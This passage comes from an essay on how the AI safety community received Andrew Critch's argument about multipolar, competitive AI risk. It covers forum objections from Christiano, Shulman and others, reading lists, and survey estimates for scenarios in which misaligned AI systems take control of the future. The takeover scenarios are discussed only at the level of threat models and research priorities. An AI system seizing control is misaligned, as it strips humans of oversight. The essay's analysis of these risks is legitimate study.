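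Christiano didn't see why they would. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money and shrink, and selection would work against it. Competition can favour firms that care only about profit, but that is a reason for them to exploit one another. He asked for a concrete example of the cooperation Critch had in mind. Critch answered that he would try to sort out the confusions in a new post. This seems to me the weakest joint in the production web

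, since firms that merely compete still need customers, and the story has to explain why the owners cease to be among them.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that a few powers control most of the world's economy and weapons and have so far avoided destroying one another. If their AI advisers honestly warned that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die, those powers would have the means and the motive to stop it. He thought reasonably obedient and truthful AIs would remove well over half of the risk. Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between cultures this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI at about 3% at most.

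Kosoy and Christiano both restated a problem about many AIs as a problem about one, which is a sign of sidelining. But they also gave reasons, asked Critch which step they had misunderstood, and named conditions under which he would be right, so this is argued rejection. They claimed that a world of many AIs is fairly safe if each one does what its owner wants, whereas the usual argument is that competition would soon end in a singleton.

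Other readers were more favourable. LessWrong's moderators featured the post. A later reviewer called it one of the most important ever written on the subject, because it highlights a danger that is easy to miss from a "rationalist mindset", and has made everyone they mentor study it. Someone replied that the biggest problems do involve agents with goals, and that the post distracted from them. This reply nearly dismisses the post without argument, but the commenter referred to Kosoy's and Christiano's comments for the reasons.

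### What newcomers read

Reading lists show what established researchers think newcomers need. The *AI Futurism Reading List* comes from a fellowship run by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use untrusted AIs safely, and dates from May 2026 or later. Its sections on timelines and takeover include *What Failure Looks Like* but neither *Superintelligence* nor *The Age of Em*. The compiler says the selection is opinionated and favours Redwood's own topics.

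The list does cover rivalry. One of its four weeks deals with companies and governments, including relations between the United States and China, and the optional readings include work by the economist Thomas Schelling on threats and bargaining. The competitors in these sections are mostly humans who own AIs, and the period covered is before or during the arrival of very powerful systems. The sections don't discuss wages in a world of copyable workers or what selection would do to those workers' minds.

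The absence of *Superintelligence* from the list isn't evidence about chapter 11 in particular, since a newcomer following the same sections won't read Bostrom's chapters on control either. The list still covers the control problem through newer work on scheming and takeover, but it no longer covers the economics of a multipolar world.

Elsewhere, Critch's post seems to have become the standard text. A strategy curriculum from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, linked to it in March 2024, and Oregon State University's AI alignment reading group devoted a session to it. AI Impacts lists destructive competition separately among the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and briefly makes the same argument as chapter 11, that selection favours whatever behaviour survives best, even if all parties dislike the outcome.

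Christiano's post had an even smoother reception. Within two years it supplied two of the five scenarios in the survey. It describes many AIs, but each has been trained towards the wrong goal, so a reader who thinks in terms of the control problem can accept it without asking a different question. Clarke and colleagues grouped its two parts with the "Superintelligence" scenario, as cases of one or more misaligned systems taking control of the future. The part of Critch's argument that readers resisted was his suggestion that the trouble might lie in the interactions between AIs.

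### From belief to work

The survey found that researchers considered the single-AI scenario about as likely as each of the others, though it had received far more scrutiny. This might suggest that researchers were working on the wrong things. A commenter on the survey roughly estimated that research on cooperation should be only half as valuable as research on hard alignment problems. One of the organizers replied that scenarios don't correspond neatly to fields of research, since better cooperation could make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

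The same overlap can justify a lot of work on control. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AIs a total of 50%. If control research prevented a tenth of the catastrophes in all three (a fraction chosen only for illustration), it would prevent 5% of the total. Preventing a tenth of the wars, which got 12%, would prevent 1.2%. People with these beliefs could sensibly put most of their effort into control even if they expected a world with many AIs. But if Critch is right that competition makes owners loosen their control, some of that 5% would still happen, however good the research was.

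The gap may also reflect doubts about tractability. Critch recommended work on learning by many AIs together and on methods for making collective choices. Shulman doubted that the first would help much, because smart and obedient AIs could do it later and the urgent coordination problems were between humans. Christiano agreed that coordination matters but expected more from improving existing institutions than from either kind of technical work. Someone with these views could take multipolar dangers seriously and still have no computer science research to suggest.

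Money probably mattered too. When Open Philanthropy paid Hanson to study a multipolar scenario in 2016, it was fairly sure that nobody else would. Framing may have affected both funding and the choice of projects, as Critch's experience suggests. He complained that whenever he said alignment wasn't the most valuable thing for the next researcher to work on, people thought he was telling them to stop working on it, and defended it. He said that nearly everyone concerned with existential risk worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, answered that he had pushed back because he thought that Critch's claim was false and that many people would read it. He had since come to think that a researcher's own interests matter more than which field is better on average.

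In the same discussion, Critch predicted that these researchers would keep neglecting the dynamics of many parties with many AIs for at least another three to five years. He seems to have been right, since four years later *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* still found that most research concerned single systems. A major reason he gave was that people like Christiano, who had read his case and told him their objections, doubted the particular kinds of work he was advocating.
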